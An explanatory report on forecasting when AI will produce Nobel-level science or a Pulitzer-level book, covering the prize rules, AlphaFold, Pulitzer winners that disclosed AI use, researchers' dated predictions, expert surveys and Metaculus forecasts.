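# Forecasting AI milestones in science and literature: a Nobel-level discovery, a Pulitzer-level book, and how to score the predictions

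## The two prizes and what each milestone could mean

A milestone forecast is a prediction that artificial intelligence (AI) will achieve a specific thing by some date, or that it will achieve one thing before another. Researchers have made such forecasts about a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize and a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, an American award for journalism and literature. They disagree about when AI will reach each milestone and which it will reach first.

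Prizes are convenient for forecasters because other people judge the work every year and announce the results publicly. But each prize has its own schedule and rules about credit, so a machine's work may win long after the machine did it, or never. Forecasters can also easily word a prediction about a prize so that half of it has already come true.

### What a science Nobel rewards, and when

Alfred Nobel's 1895 will founded five annual prizes. Three are for science (physics, chemistry, and physiology or medicine) and the others are for literature and peace, so anyone forecasting "an AI Nobel" should specify the field. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chooses the laureates in physics and chemistry, and the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet chooses those in medicine. Under the will, the physics prize goes to "the person who shall have made the most important discovery or invention",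 and the wording for the other two sciences is similar.

The Nobel Foundation's statutes limit each prize to three people, though the awarding body can split the money between two separate works. Work by someone who has died is not eligible, but a winner who dies before the ceremony still counts as a winner. Each awarding body may decide whether its prize can go to an institution, and the science bodies have only ever given theirs to named people.

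Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year. The statutes relaxed this to allow prizes for the most recent achievements, and for older work if its significance has only recently become apparent. According to Scientific American, the practice of sharing prizes also comes from the statutes. Hendrik Lorentz and Pieter Zeeman shared the physics prize as early as 1902.

Nobel nominations close on 1 February, the winners are announced in October, and they receive their medals on 10 December. A discovery published in January could in principle win that autumn, but the award delay, the time between finishing work and receiving a prize for it, is usually years or decades. One reason is that the statutes require "experience or expert scrutiny" to have shown that the work is of outstanding importance, and experience takes time to accumulate.

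### What a Pulitzer rewards, and when

Columbia University gives the Pulitzers each spring on the recommendation of the Pulitzer Prize Board. There are normally 23: 15 for journalism, six for books, and one each for drama and music. The book categories are fiction, history, biography, memoir or autobiography, poetry, and general nonfiction.

The Pulitzer Prizes' *Books Submission FAQ, Guidelines and Requirements* requires an author to be a US citizen, a permanent resident, or someone whose longtime primary home has been the United States. The book must be on sale in hardcover or bound paperback from a US-based press. An ebook alone does not qualify, but a self-published paperback does, and anyone may submit an eligible book for a $75 fee. The entry requirements are easy to meet, but the competition is heavy. More than 1,400 books are entered each year, according to the Pulitzer Prizes' *Administration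 of the Prizes*, or around 230 per category. Six juries, currently of five judges each, read them and nominate three per category. The Board meets in early May and picks a winner by majority vote. It can also vote to give no award, or choose a book that no jury nominated if three-quarters of its members agree.

Books are eligible for the Pulitzer only in the year they first appear. The juries do most of their reading in the second half of that year, and the Board decides the following May, between four months (for a book published on 31 December) and sixteen months (for one published on 1 January) after publication. A book that the jury passes over cannot be considered again, even in a revised edition. This is the biggest difference from the Nobel, which could still go to an overlooked 2026 discovery in 2046, as long as the people credited with it are alive.

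The prize calendars affect any forecast with a deadline. Suppose someone bets that an AI-written book will win a Pulitzer by the end of 2030. The last prizes that count are those of May 2030, which cover books published in 2029, so a book published in 2030 can't win the bet. A Nobel bet with the same deadline has a formal cut-off of 1 February 2030, when nominations close, only a month after the Pulitzer's. The prizes differ in timing mainly because the Nobel committees wait so long in practice to recognize a discovery.

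The journalism prizes follow much the same calendar as the book prizes, but they largely reward finding something out, while the fiction and poetry prizes reward the writing. Most of the journalism categories honour reporting done "using any available journalistic tool", a phrase that appears in no book category. In that respect a journalism Pulitzer is closer to a science Nobel than to a Pulitzer for fiction, and the difference matters when people use AI tools in their work.

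### Four readings of each milestone

"AI wins a Nobel" and "AI writes a Pulitzer-level book" can each mean at least four things, because defining either milestone involves two separate choices.

The meaning of each milestone depends on two choices. The first is whether the work must win the prize (the award reading) or only be judged good enough to win it (the calibre reading). The second is how much of the work AI must do. Work is AI-assisted if humans led it and AI made a material contribution, and AI-authored if AI did it with little or no human involvement. The grid below combines the two choices and is filled in as of December 2026.

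| Reading | Nobel-level science | Pulitzer-level work |
|---|---|---|
| Award, AI-assisted | October 2024, AlphaFold (chemistry) | By May 2024 in journalism; unknown for books |
| Award, AI-authored | No case | No case |
| Calibre, AI-assisted | 2020, AlphaFold 2 | By December 2023 in journalism; unknown for books |
| Calibre, AI-authored | Depends on who judges | Depends on who judges |

Under the calibre reading, the forecast no longer depends on the committees' schedules, but somebody has to decide what is good enough. For books, the juries nominate 18 a year and normally six win, which leaves a dozen that expert readers thought worthy of the prize. "Pulitzer calibre" could mean as good as those finalists or better than that year's winner, and the gap between the two may be large. In science the problem is more about timing. If a discovery's importance only becomes clear later, a panel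 that meets in the month of publication may well overrate or underrate it.

### AlphaFold and the 2024 chemistry prize

The chemistry prize announced in October 2024 is the clearest candidate for an AI-assisted Nobel. Half of it went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new kinds of proteins.

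A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Predicting this shape from the amino acid sequence had been an open problem for about 50 years. Since 1994, teams have competed every two years to predict protein structures from their sequences in a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. AlphaFold 2, a neural network trained on known proteins, won the 2020 round with predictions that often came close to laboratory measurements. *AI was central to two of 2024's Nobel prize categories* (Cristianini, 2024) credits AlphaFold 2 with solving the problem.

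Whether AlphaFold counts as "AI-assisted" science depends on what the achievement is. If it is the set of predicted structures, then AI did the predicting and people led the project, which fits the definition well. If it is the method, then Hassabis and Jumper invented the AI without its help. The assisted row still seems the best place for AlphaFold, because the network is valuable for working out what people cannot, but someone who lost a bet on that classification could reasonably dispute it.

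Baker's half is a weaker case because the computer program he used, Rosetta, had its early successes at protein design long before the current kind of AI. The physics prize of the same year is weaker still, because no AI contributed to the winning work. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won it for work that helped to found machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data.

The rules on credit make this harder to judge. Cristianini points out that scientific papers may have 30 or more authors, while at most three people can share a Nobel, and that it is becoming less clear where the scientist's contribution ends and the tool's begins. A forecaster can't tell from a list of laureates how much of the work a machine did.

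### The Pulitzer winners who disclosed AI

The Pulitzers have at least some record of AI use, because the 2024 competition was the first in which the Board required journalism entrants to disclose it. Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site that covers the news industry, reported in *Five of this year’s Pulitzer finalists are AI-powered* (2024) that five of the 45 finalists disclosed using AI. Two of the five won when the prizes were announced on 6 May 2024, five months before the AlphaFold prize. Nieman Lab's *For the first time, two Pulitzer winners disclosed using AI* (2024) describes how each winner used AI.

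The local reporting prize went to "Missing in Chicago", a series by City Bureau and the Invisible Institute about how police handled the cases of missing and murdered Black women. Trina Reynolds-Tyler, the institute's data director, had been building a machine learning tool called Judy since 2021. About 200 volunteers labelled police misconduct files by hand to create its training data. Judy then searched the written accounts in thousands of files from 2011 to 2015 and identified 54 allegations related to missing persons. These guided much of the reporting that followed.

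The other winner was the New York Times, whose international reporting prize covered several stories on the war in Gaza. For one of them, from December 2023, journalists marked bomb craters by hand on satellite images to train an object-detection program to find more. After removing false matches such as shadows and pools of water, they found over 200 craters in southern Gaza consistent with 2,000-pound bombs.

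AI made a material contribution to both investigations by any ordinary standard. The crater count was the central finding of its story, and people probably wouldn't have searched that much imagery by eye. It is less certain that these were the first AI-assisted Pulitzer winners. Marjorie Miller, who administers the prizes, told Nieman Lab that earlier winners may have used simple machine learning and that 2024 was the first year anyone had asked. May 2024 is therefore the latest possible date for the milestone. AlphaFold's date may also be only the latest possible one, because the Nobel statutes contain no disclosure rule.

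The pattern continued in 2025. *AI and Pulitzers* (2025), a blog post that relays Nieman Lab's reporting, lists four projects that used AI among that year's honoured entries. They include a forensic analysis of video and images that contradicted the Israeli military's account of how two journalists died, and a database of people killed by US police officers using supposedly less lethal force. The projects used AI for research, not for writing.

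In 2026 the number of awardees who disclosed AI reached a record eight, five winners and three finalists, as reported in The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*. By then the tools were more often large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots, than programs trained for a single job. The article describes four of the eight cases:

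- The Minnesota Star Tribune, whose staff won the breaking news prize, used ChatGPT to translate a shooter's diary written in imitation Cyrillic letters. Language experts checked the translation.
- The Associated Press, which won for international reporting, used a language model to search tens of thousands of leaked documents about Chinese surveillance technology.
- The New York Times sorted the US securities regulator's cryptocurrency cases by hand, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to check the sorting.
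- The Wall Street Journal, a finalist for its coverage of floods in Texas, used an in-house model to summarise thousands of public documents.

Some of these uses matter more than others. Using AI to search a leak that is too big to read can determine what a story contains. A second check on work that people have already done probably could have been skipped, and a strict judge might not call it material. The growing count therefore shows that AI has become ordinary in prize-winning newsrooms, but it is weak evidence of how much AI contributed to the winning work.

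None of these cases is a book. The Board is extending its disclosure requirement to books starting with the 2027 prizes. An author who used AI heavily for a winning history or novel in 2025 did not have to tell anyone, so such a book may already have won without the public knowing.

### How the wording supplies the order

A forecast that a machine-assisted Nobel will come before a machine-written Pulitzer is already correct as of December 2026. On the ordinary view of AlphaFold, a machine-assisted Nobel was awarded in October 2024, and no machine-written work has won a Pulitzer. This order doesn't show that machines are better suited to science than to literature, because a machine-assisted Pulitzer has also come before a machine-authored Nobel. Together, the two results show only that helping is easier than doing the whole job.

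There is some justification for using "assisted" as the standard for a Nobel and "written" as the standard for a Pulitzer. Scientists have always used instruments, and nobody thinks less of a discovery because a telescope was involved. With a novel, the sentences are the achievement, so most people would not care about a machine that only looked up facts for the author. The wording may reflect what interests people about each prize, but it sets an easier standard for science. A forecaster who claims that science will come first has to show that it would do so if both were held to the same standard.

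Even when both milestones are limited to AI-assisted work, which came first depends on how they are counted. By date of award, journalism came first, in May 2024, and science followed in October 2024. By date of the work, science came first by about three years, since AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020 and the Gaza crater story from December 2023. If only books count as Pulitzer work, the order is unknown, because nobody asked the authors whether they had used AI. On every reading, the order is still open for a discovery that AI makes largely by itself and a book that AI writes largely by itself.

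## Dated predictions by named researchers

Several AI researchers have publicly predicted when AI will make a Nobel-level discovery. Far fewer seem to have done so for a Pulitzer-level book, and those who made predictions about AI writing mostly chose an easier milestone, such as a publishable book. A few of the forecasts give a deadline and a probability, but others are so vague that hardly any outcome could prove them wrong.

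### Discoveries by people and AI together

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, ended a lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026 with a list of dated predictions. One was that a team of people and an AI system will make a discovery in April 2027 that "will subsequently get a Nobel Prize". The transcript is in *Import AI 458* (2026), an issue of his newsletter. This is an AI-assisted milestone on the award reading, but the date applies only to the discovery, and the prize can come at any time afterwards.

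This makes the prediction very hard to prove wrong. Nominations for the 2027 prizes must arrive by 31 January, so a discovery made in April could win no earlier than October 2028. Even if no prize comes then or in the following ten years, Clark could still be right, because the awards usually come long after the discovery.

The prediction is also less bold than it sounds. The three science prizes reward three to six pieces of work a year, so a typical year of research probably produces a few future winners, or one every two to four months. If most laboratories are using AI by spring 2027, at least some of those discoveries will involve it. Clark could therefore easily be wrong if he meant exactly April 2027, but he has a good chance of being right if he meant "by April 2027" and the judges are generous about what counts as an AI contribution.

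Clark's reasons concern AI progress as a whole. Models have improved fairly predictably as companies spent more on computing power and data, and he argues that the hundreds of billions of dollars now being spent on computing facilities guarantee some further progress. He expects AI to speed up any science where it can run experiments and learn from the results, starting with a few areas. He also thinks AI may be able to develop its own successors within two years. If he is right about all this, a prizewinning discovery made with AI's help is likely at some point, but his reasons are not specific to April 2027, and he gave no probability. In a speech at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026, which he published in *Import AI 477* (2026), Clark said that the year had brought the first signs that AI may be capable of frontier science.

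The Oxford list has one item about writing. Clark expects that by November 2027 he will spend more time reading AI-generated science fiction tailored to his taste than the regular kind. One reader's habits are of little use for predicting when AI will write a book that a Pulitzer jury would admire, because someone might well prefer a story made to order over a better one written for everybody.

Jack Clark's Nobel prediction has already changed in retelling. An audience member writing as softanimalsiyer (2026) recorded it in *Notes from Jack Clark's Lecture at Oxford* as a joint team that "wins a Nobel Prize" in April 2027, although Nobel Prizes are not awarded in April. Clark appears to have replied under the post, thanking the writer for an accurate write-up.

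David Pendlebury, who heads the research group at the analytics firm Clarivate, made a looser forecast of the same kind. In an article of 6 October, he told The Jakarta Post (2024) that he was sure AI-aided research would win a Nobel within the next decade. He thought it would be out of character for the committee to honour AlphaFold so soon after its 2021 paper. The committee honoured it three days later, so his forecast was right, although he had misjudged the award delay.

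### One date for both milestones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a forecast that covers both science and literature. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defined "powerful AI" as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Such a system can prove unsolved theorems, "write extremely good novels", work alone on a task for weeks, and direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

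If the milestones refer to the calibre of the work, Amodei's forecast covers AI-authored work in both fields, though "extremely good" may be a lower standard than a Pulitzer. The forecast is also about ability, and a system could be able to make a great discovery some time before it makes one, particularly if the experiments are slow. Amodei's definition allows for delays in the physical world.

Amodei's predicted date has changed in retellings, as Clark's predicted event did. Fast Company (2024) reported the original date as "as early as 2026", which gives the earliest plausible date but no deadline. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei again wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further off. But at Davos that month, the moderator asked whether he stood by his statement that a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields would arrive by 2026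 or 2027. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he answered that he didn't think this would turn out to be far off. He could see it taking a few years, but found it very hard to see it taking longer.

Amodei gave probabilities the next month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (episode *Dario Amodei*). He put 90% on getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to 95% or 99%, so anyone scoring him would have to choose which figure to use.

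Amodei attributes about half of the missing 10% to shocks to the whole industry, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys chip factories, and the other half to tasks whose results are hard to verify. His examples of these tasks include writing a novel and making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing method that won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He therefore puts the two milestones in the same category, and he seems to expect that if AI can't learn one of them from training on tasks whose answers can be tested automatically, it will struggle with the other too.

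Clark has backed Amodei's timeline more than once. In March 2025 he told Politico that "we have this notion" of AI matching or exceeding Nobel winners in late 2026 or early 2027. That August he wrote that the system Amodei had defined was on track to be "buildable end of 2026", but that many things could prevent it. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress*, a blog post, quotes the August remark and disputes it, partly because some of Amodei's earlier projections had fallen short. Amodei's definition includes novels, so Clark's endorsement is also an indirect forecast about literature.

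Anthropic benefits if people believe its technology is about to become extraordinary. In *Politico*, a blog post about the interview, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he tends to ignore such statements from AI labs because the labs are raising money and trying to influence policy, but that he takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter. The labs' leaders also deserve some weight as forecasters because they see unreleased models before anyone else.

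Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has a similar commercial interest but predicts a later date. At Davos he stood by his earlier forecast of a 50% chance that a system with all the cognitive capabilities of a human would exist by the end of the decade. He thought that coming up with a new question or hypothesis was much harder than solving an existing problem, and that AI might still lack one or two ingredients for it. His forecast would cover a great novelist's abilities as well as a great scientist's, but he didn't predict them separately.

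### AI scientists that work alone

Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony AI, proposed the Nobel Turing Challenge in 2016. The goal is to build a system that can make a discovery worthy of a Nobel by 2050. According to Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, the system would have to do the research "fully or highly autonomously", generating the hypotheses, planning the experiments and analysing the data. The challenge therefore concerns AI-authored work that is good enough for a Nobel, whether or not it wins one. The date is a target, and people often set targets they doubt anyone will reach, so missing it wouldn't show that Kitano had forecast badly.

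Ross King of the University of Cambridge, who helps to organise the challenge, told the magazine in October 2025 that AI will almost certainly become good enough to win Nobels, and that the question was whether it would take 50 years or 10. The article presents this as a hint that the milestone may come before 2050. King's range runs from 2035 to 2075, which is 25 years after Kitano's target. Such wide uncertainty may be sensible, but it means his timing can't be proved wrong until 2075.

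In the same article, Sam Rodriques was the only one of the three to give a single near deadline. He said that AI could make a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", most likely in materials science or the treatment of diseases such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. Rodriques runs FutureHouse, a San Francisco research lab that is trying to build AI scientists. He expects AI to start as an assistant for specific tasks, then learn to develop and evaluate its own hypotheses, and finally ask its own questions and perform its own experiments without humans. A sceptic could hold him to the 2030 deadline if they first agreed on a judge and on how much human help to allow.

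Some researchers predict the opposite. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, responding to Clark's Politico interview in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, wrote that he highly doubted AI would conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work on its own in the next few years. He fully expected it to be useful to future laureates, so his view is compatible with Clark's Oxford prediction, which only requires a joint team. Marcus also has a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage that covers Nobel-calibre and Pulitzer-calibre work. Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, told Grove (2026), in *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?*, that AI would not matter more than people to prizewinning research in his lifetime.

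### What researchers predicted about writing

The clearest dated forecast about a Pulitzer concerns journalism. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, had co-founded Narrative Science, a company whose software turned sports statistics and other data into short written stories. In September 2011, the New York Times quoted his reply to a "media maven" who thought a program might win a journalism Pulitzer within 20 years. Hammond predicted it would happen within five, and he wanted the winner to be his company's technology (Narrative Science, 2011).

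No program had won the prize by the deadline. When the newspaper revisited the company in February 2016, Hammond still considered the prize a worthy goal but a more distant one, according to the account reproduced in Northwestern Engineering's *NY Times Spotlights Hammond's Narrative Science* (2016). By then most of the company's 70 customers were in fields like finance and consulting. The unnamed commentator's 20-year forecast remains open until 2031.

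In November 2021, Harvard computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos said in the Harvard Gazette's *When will a robot write a novel?* that AI might be able to write "trashy novels" as soon as the next year, but would not write a "true novel" in the foreseeable future. The programs of the time could keep tens of sentences coherent, which he thought was nearly enough for formulaic genres with predictable plots. He thought more ambitious fiction required an ability to handle meaning that AI lacked.

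Gajos said he was speaking partly as a reader. Fiction grips him because he feels he is "engaging with another human who wants me to reimagine the world". If a true novel needs a human author, no machine can write one, however good its prose becomes, and his forecast is true by definition. If he meant quality alone, the forecast could be false, but he didn't say who would judge it or by when.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo is one of the few forecasters to cover both science and literature in one dated list. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), he gave a probability of more than 50% to AI writing "award-winning short stories and publishable 50k-word books" by the end of 2025. He expected the best humans to still be better at writing novels and making scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems, though he thought AI would have proved at least one new theorem by then. He expected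 most of the list to come true in about two years, but he added nine months because other people might apply different standards.

Ngo ranked AI systems by the longest tasks on which they could match human experts, and argued that staying coherent over long periods is very hard for machines. On his scale, writing short articles requires matching an expert given one hour, writing insightful essays requires matching one given a day, and making new scientific discoveries requires matching one given a month. He didn't place novels on the scale. His predictions for 2025 put short fiction ahead of major science but don't indicate whether the best novels or the biggest discoveries would come first.

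### Which predictions could be scored

The table lists the main forecasts in a common format, in the order they were made. The fifth column gives the cell of the earlier grid that best fits each forecast.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Cell | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, September 2011 | A program wins a journalism Pulitzer | September 2016 | None | Award, AI-authored | Probability |
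| Kitano, 2016 | AI alone makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2050, as a target | None | Calibre, AI-authored | Judge, probability |
| Gajos, November 2021 | AI writes no "true novel" | "Foreseeable future" | None | Calibre, AI-authored | Event, date, probability |
| Ngo, 2023 | AI writes award-winning stories and publishable books | End of 2025 | Over 50% | AI-authored, below Pulitzer level | Which award, exact probability |
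| Pendlebury, October 2024 | AI-aided research wins a Nobel | October 2034 | "Sure" | Award, AI-assisted | How much aid counts |
| Clark, March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel winners | Early 2027 | None | Calibre, AI-authored | Judge, probability |
| King, October 2025 | AI is good enough to win Nobels | 2035 or 2075 | "Almost certain" | Calibre, AI-authored | Date, judge |
| Rodriques, October 2025 | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 | None | Calibre, AI-authored | Judge, probability |
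| Hassabis, repeated January 2026 | AI has all human cognitive capabilities | End of the decade | 50% | Calibre, AI-authored, both fields by implication | Judge |
| Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses", good at science and novels | Ten years; one to three years | 90%; about 50% | Calibre, AI-authored, both fields | Judge |
| Clark, May 2026 | People and AI make a discovery that later wins a Nobel | April 2027 for the discovery | None | Award, AI-assisted | Date of prize, probability |

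None of these forecasts combines a clear event, a firm deadline and an exact probability. Hammond and Pendlebury named real prizes, whose outcomes anyone can check, but neither gave a percentage. Treating Hammond's flat "will" as 100% would be harsh, since he was promoting a young company and probably didn't mean that failure was impossible. Amodei and Hassabis gave percentages, but for systems so general that people may argue for years about whether they have arrived. Ngo came close to supplying all three, but there are hundreds of short story awards, many of them minor, and anyone can self-publish a 50,000-word book.

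Amodei's February forecast would need the least change to be scorable. If he and a critic agreed on a panel to judge the novels and the discoveries, they could score his 50% in 2029 and his 90% in 2036. They could also score the two fields separately, though his wording doesn't separate them.

None of these researchers said outright whether the Nobel-level discovery or the Pulitzer-level book would come first. Comparing Rodriques's prediction of 2030 with Gajos's statement that he didn't expect a true novel gives only weak evidence that the discovery would, because the two men spoke four years apart and AI writing improved enormously in between.

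## What surveys and forecasting platforms expect

Surveys cover many tasks at once, so they sometimes include forecasts for both a discovery and a book, which individual researchers rarely make together. A series of surveys of AI researchers is the most useful here because it produced dates for both fiction and mathematics. Newer surveys and forecasting platforms have more information on Nobel-level science than on literature.

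### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before. About a fifth of them, 352 people, responded, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the results. Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and in 2023, when they widened it to six publication venues and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results.

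Respondents estimated when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore count as feasible even if no system has published a book or won a prize. The table gives the median year by which respondents thought each task had an even chance of being feasible.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey |
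|---|---|---|
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | About 2027 | By 2033 |
| A novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | By 2033 |
| Theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | About 2059 | 2045 |
| A long-unsolved problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 |

Respondents expected the bestseller about ten years before the publishable theorems in the 2016 round, and at least twelve years before them in the 2023 round. Between those rounds, the expected date moved at least 16 years earlier for the bestseller and about 14 years earlier for the theorems. ChatGPT appeared between the second and third rounds, and by 2023 every respondent could have seen a machine write a passable short story.

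This is the clearest evidence from any survey that experts expect literature first, but the literary task was to write a bestseller, which is easier than writing a book that could win a Pulitzer. Many books that sell well would never interest a Pulitzer jury. The mathematics task was much stricter. In the 2016 survey, the system had to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and come up with the theorems itself. Grace's pairing therefore makes literature the easier task, the reverse of the usual pairing of an AI-assisted Nobel with an AI-written Pulitzer.

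Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for the Nobel sciences, because it has no Nobel Prize and a proof doesn't need a laboratory. The researchers might well have dated a prizewinning discovery in medicine later than the theorems, and so even further behind literature, since someone would have to run the experiments. But they would presumably have given a much earlier date for an AI-assisted discovery than for one that AI made alone.

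The individual dates are also less reliable than the size of the surveys suggests. Each respondent saw only a few randomly chosen tasks, so in 2016 just a few dozen people gave a date for any one task. The answers depended heavily on wording too. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. In 2016 the median was 45 years for tasks and about 120 years for occupations, although the answers should have been close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The gap remained in 2023, when the medians were 2047 and 2116.

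A second experiment varied the form of the answer. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years, and this group tended to give later forecasts. Both results matter to anyone using the bestseller date as a forecast of when AI will become a great novelist. The researchers were asked about a single task, and they might have given a date decades later if asked about the occupation of novelist.

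### The expert panel and its disputed 23%

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a panel of experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and about 1,400 members of the public.

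One of the institute's questions came close to covering both prizes. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but not transformative. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one.

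Readers objected that the experts hadn't given probabilities. The experts had estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the state of AI. An expert who answered 23% was therefore forecasting a vote share. Predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is similarly different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

Experts who expect the same average share of the panel to call AI progress in 2030 "rapid" can disagree about the chance that a majority will. One expert might be certain that progress will be hard to classify and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", which leaves no chance of a majority. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that the whole panel chooses "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise. That expert's average is also 23%, but the chance of a majority is 23%.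 A third could have the same average and put the chance of a majority at almost 46%, by expecting just over half the panel to choose "rapid" in those cases and nobody to choose it in the rest.

The critics were right, and the institute changed its report. The revised version says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The original wording would have been a fair approximation if the panelists were likely to agree in 2030, because if a panel always votes unanimously, the expected vote share for a scenario equals the probability that the panel chooses it. Such agreement seems unlikely. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Experts may agree more about the present than about the future, but they already disagree about how capable today's systems are.

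Even the corrected figure can't be turned into a forecast for a Pulitzer-level novel. Panelists will choose the closest of three descriptions, so many could vote for "rapid" if AI has cured cancers but still writes mediocre novels. AI could also write a superb novel while progress elsewhere is only moderate. The chance of the novel could therefore be above or below 23%. The question also can't be used to predict which would come first, because the scenario has the novels and the cures arriving by the same date.

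On a separate question about major mathematics, the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter below 30%. This question and the one about the rapid scenario don't give a fair comparison between science and literature, because the mathematics question counts substantial help from AI, while the novels in the rapid scenario are written by AI.

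The report also gives 23% as the share of experts whose median forecast had AI scoring at least 90% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. Unlike the earlier figure, this is a percentage of experts, but it isn't the probability that AI will reach that score.

Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than these experts, and the public expected less on most questions. The median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked for one of the five best-known AI companies, so the group's forecasts are limited evidence of what staff at those companies expect.

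### The public and Anthropic's staff

Anthropic surveyed its own staff in August 2026 and compared their answers with the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. These figures use the calibre reading and, like the AI Impacts surveys, concern AI's ability.

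*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how the two surveys worked. The polling company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults who had signed up to take online surveys, from 11 to 23 August, and weighted their answers to match the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from every department between 9 and 12 August and didn't weight their answers. Both groups estimated when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, ranging from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery. They were told to consider only what was technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI that way.

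Roughly 5,500 adults answered the question behind the 39%, because half of the sample was asked about 2027 instead of 2030. Between 12% and 21% of the public said they didn't know, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. If we count them as people who don't expect the discovery, the share falls to between 31% and 34%. Employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

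Public opinion on this point also seems to change easily. When Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting the discovery rose five points to 44%, more than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. According to Park, no other item changed as much. People may have been reacting to news about AI, or they may not have had a firm view before.

The gap between the public and the staff is too big for any of these details to explain. The two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, so they differ mainly about how fast it will improve. Like the company's leaders, the staff know the models well, which is a reason to trust their forecast, but their stake in the company is a reason for caution. People who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. The 91% is the share of staff who expect the ability by 2030, not the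 probability that it will arrive by then. If every employee thought the chance was 60%, all of them might say yes.

The report's four key findings cover the Nobel-level discovery, the time AI saves, the share of people's own jobs that it could do, and unemployment. None concerns creative work, so they add a forecast for science but not for literature.

### Metaculus on an AI laureate

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast future events and the site combines their answers. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022) is about the award reading. Its community forecast has moved by several years within a few months:

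| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | December 2045 | 2031 to 2141 |
| July 2025 | June 2039 | November 2029 to 2081 |
| October 2025 | September 2040 | March 2030 to 2087 |

The October figures come from a list of similar questions beside an unrelated Nobel forecast that citizen (2021) opened on the site. Only 67 people had contributed by March and 69 by July, when the median was six and a half years earlier. With so few forecasters, a handful changing their minds can move the median a long way, so the shift is weak evidence that informed opinion as a whole had changed.

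The width of the forecast is more informative than its median. In October 2025, the Metaculus community gave a 25% chance of an AI laureate by March 2030, effectively by the 2029 prizes, and a 25% chance that it would take until at least 2087. In July, Metaculus showed a 13.6% chance that no AI would win before 2200. These late dates probably reflect an expectation that the Nobel committees will keep giving the science prizes to people, however much of the work machines do, since few people can think that AI will need 175 years to do good enough science.

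The question's title doesn't specify a science prize, so a Nobel Prize in Literature for a machine would seem to count too, although most forecasters probably had science in mind.

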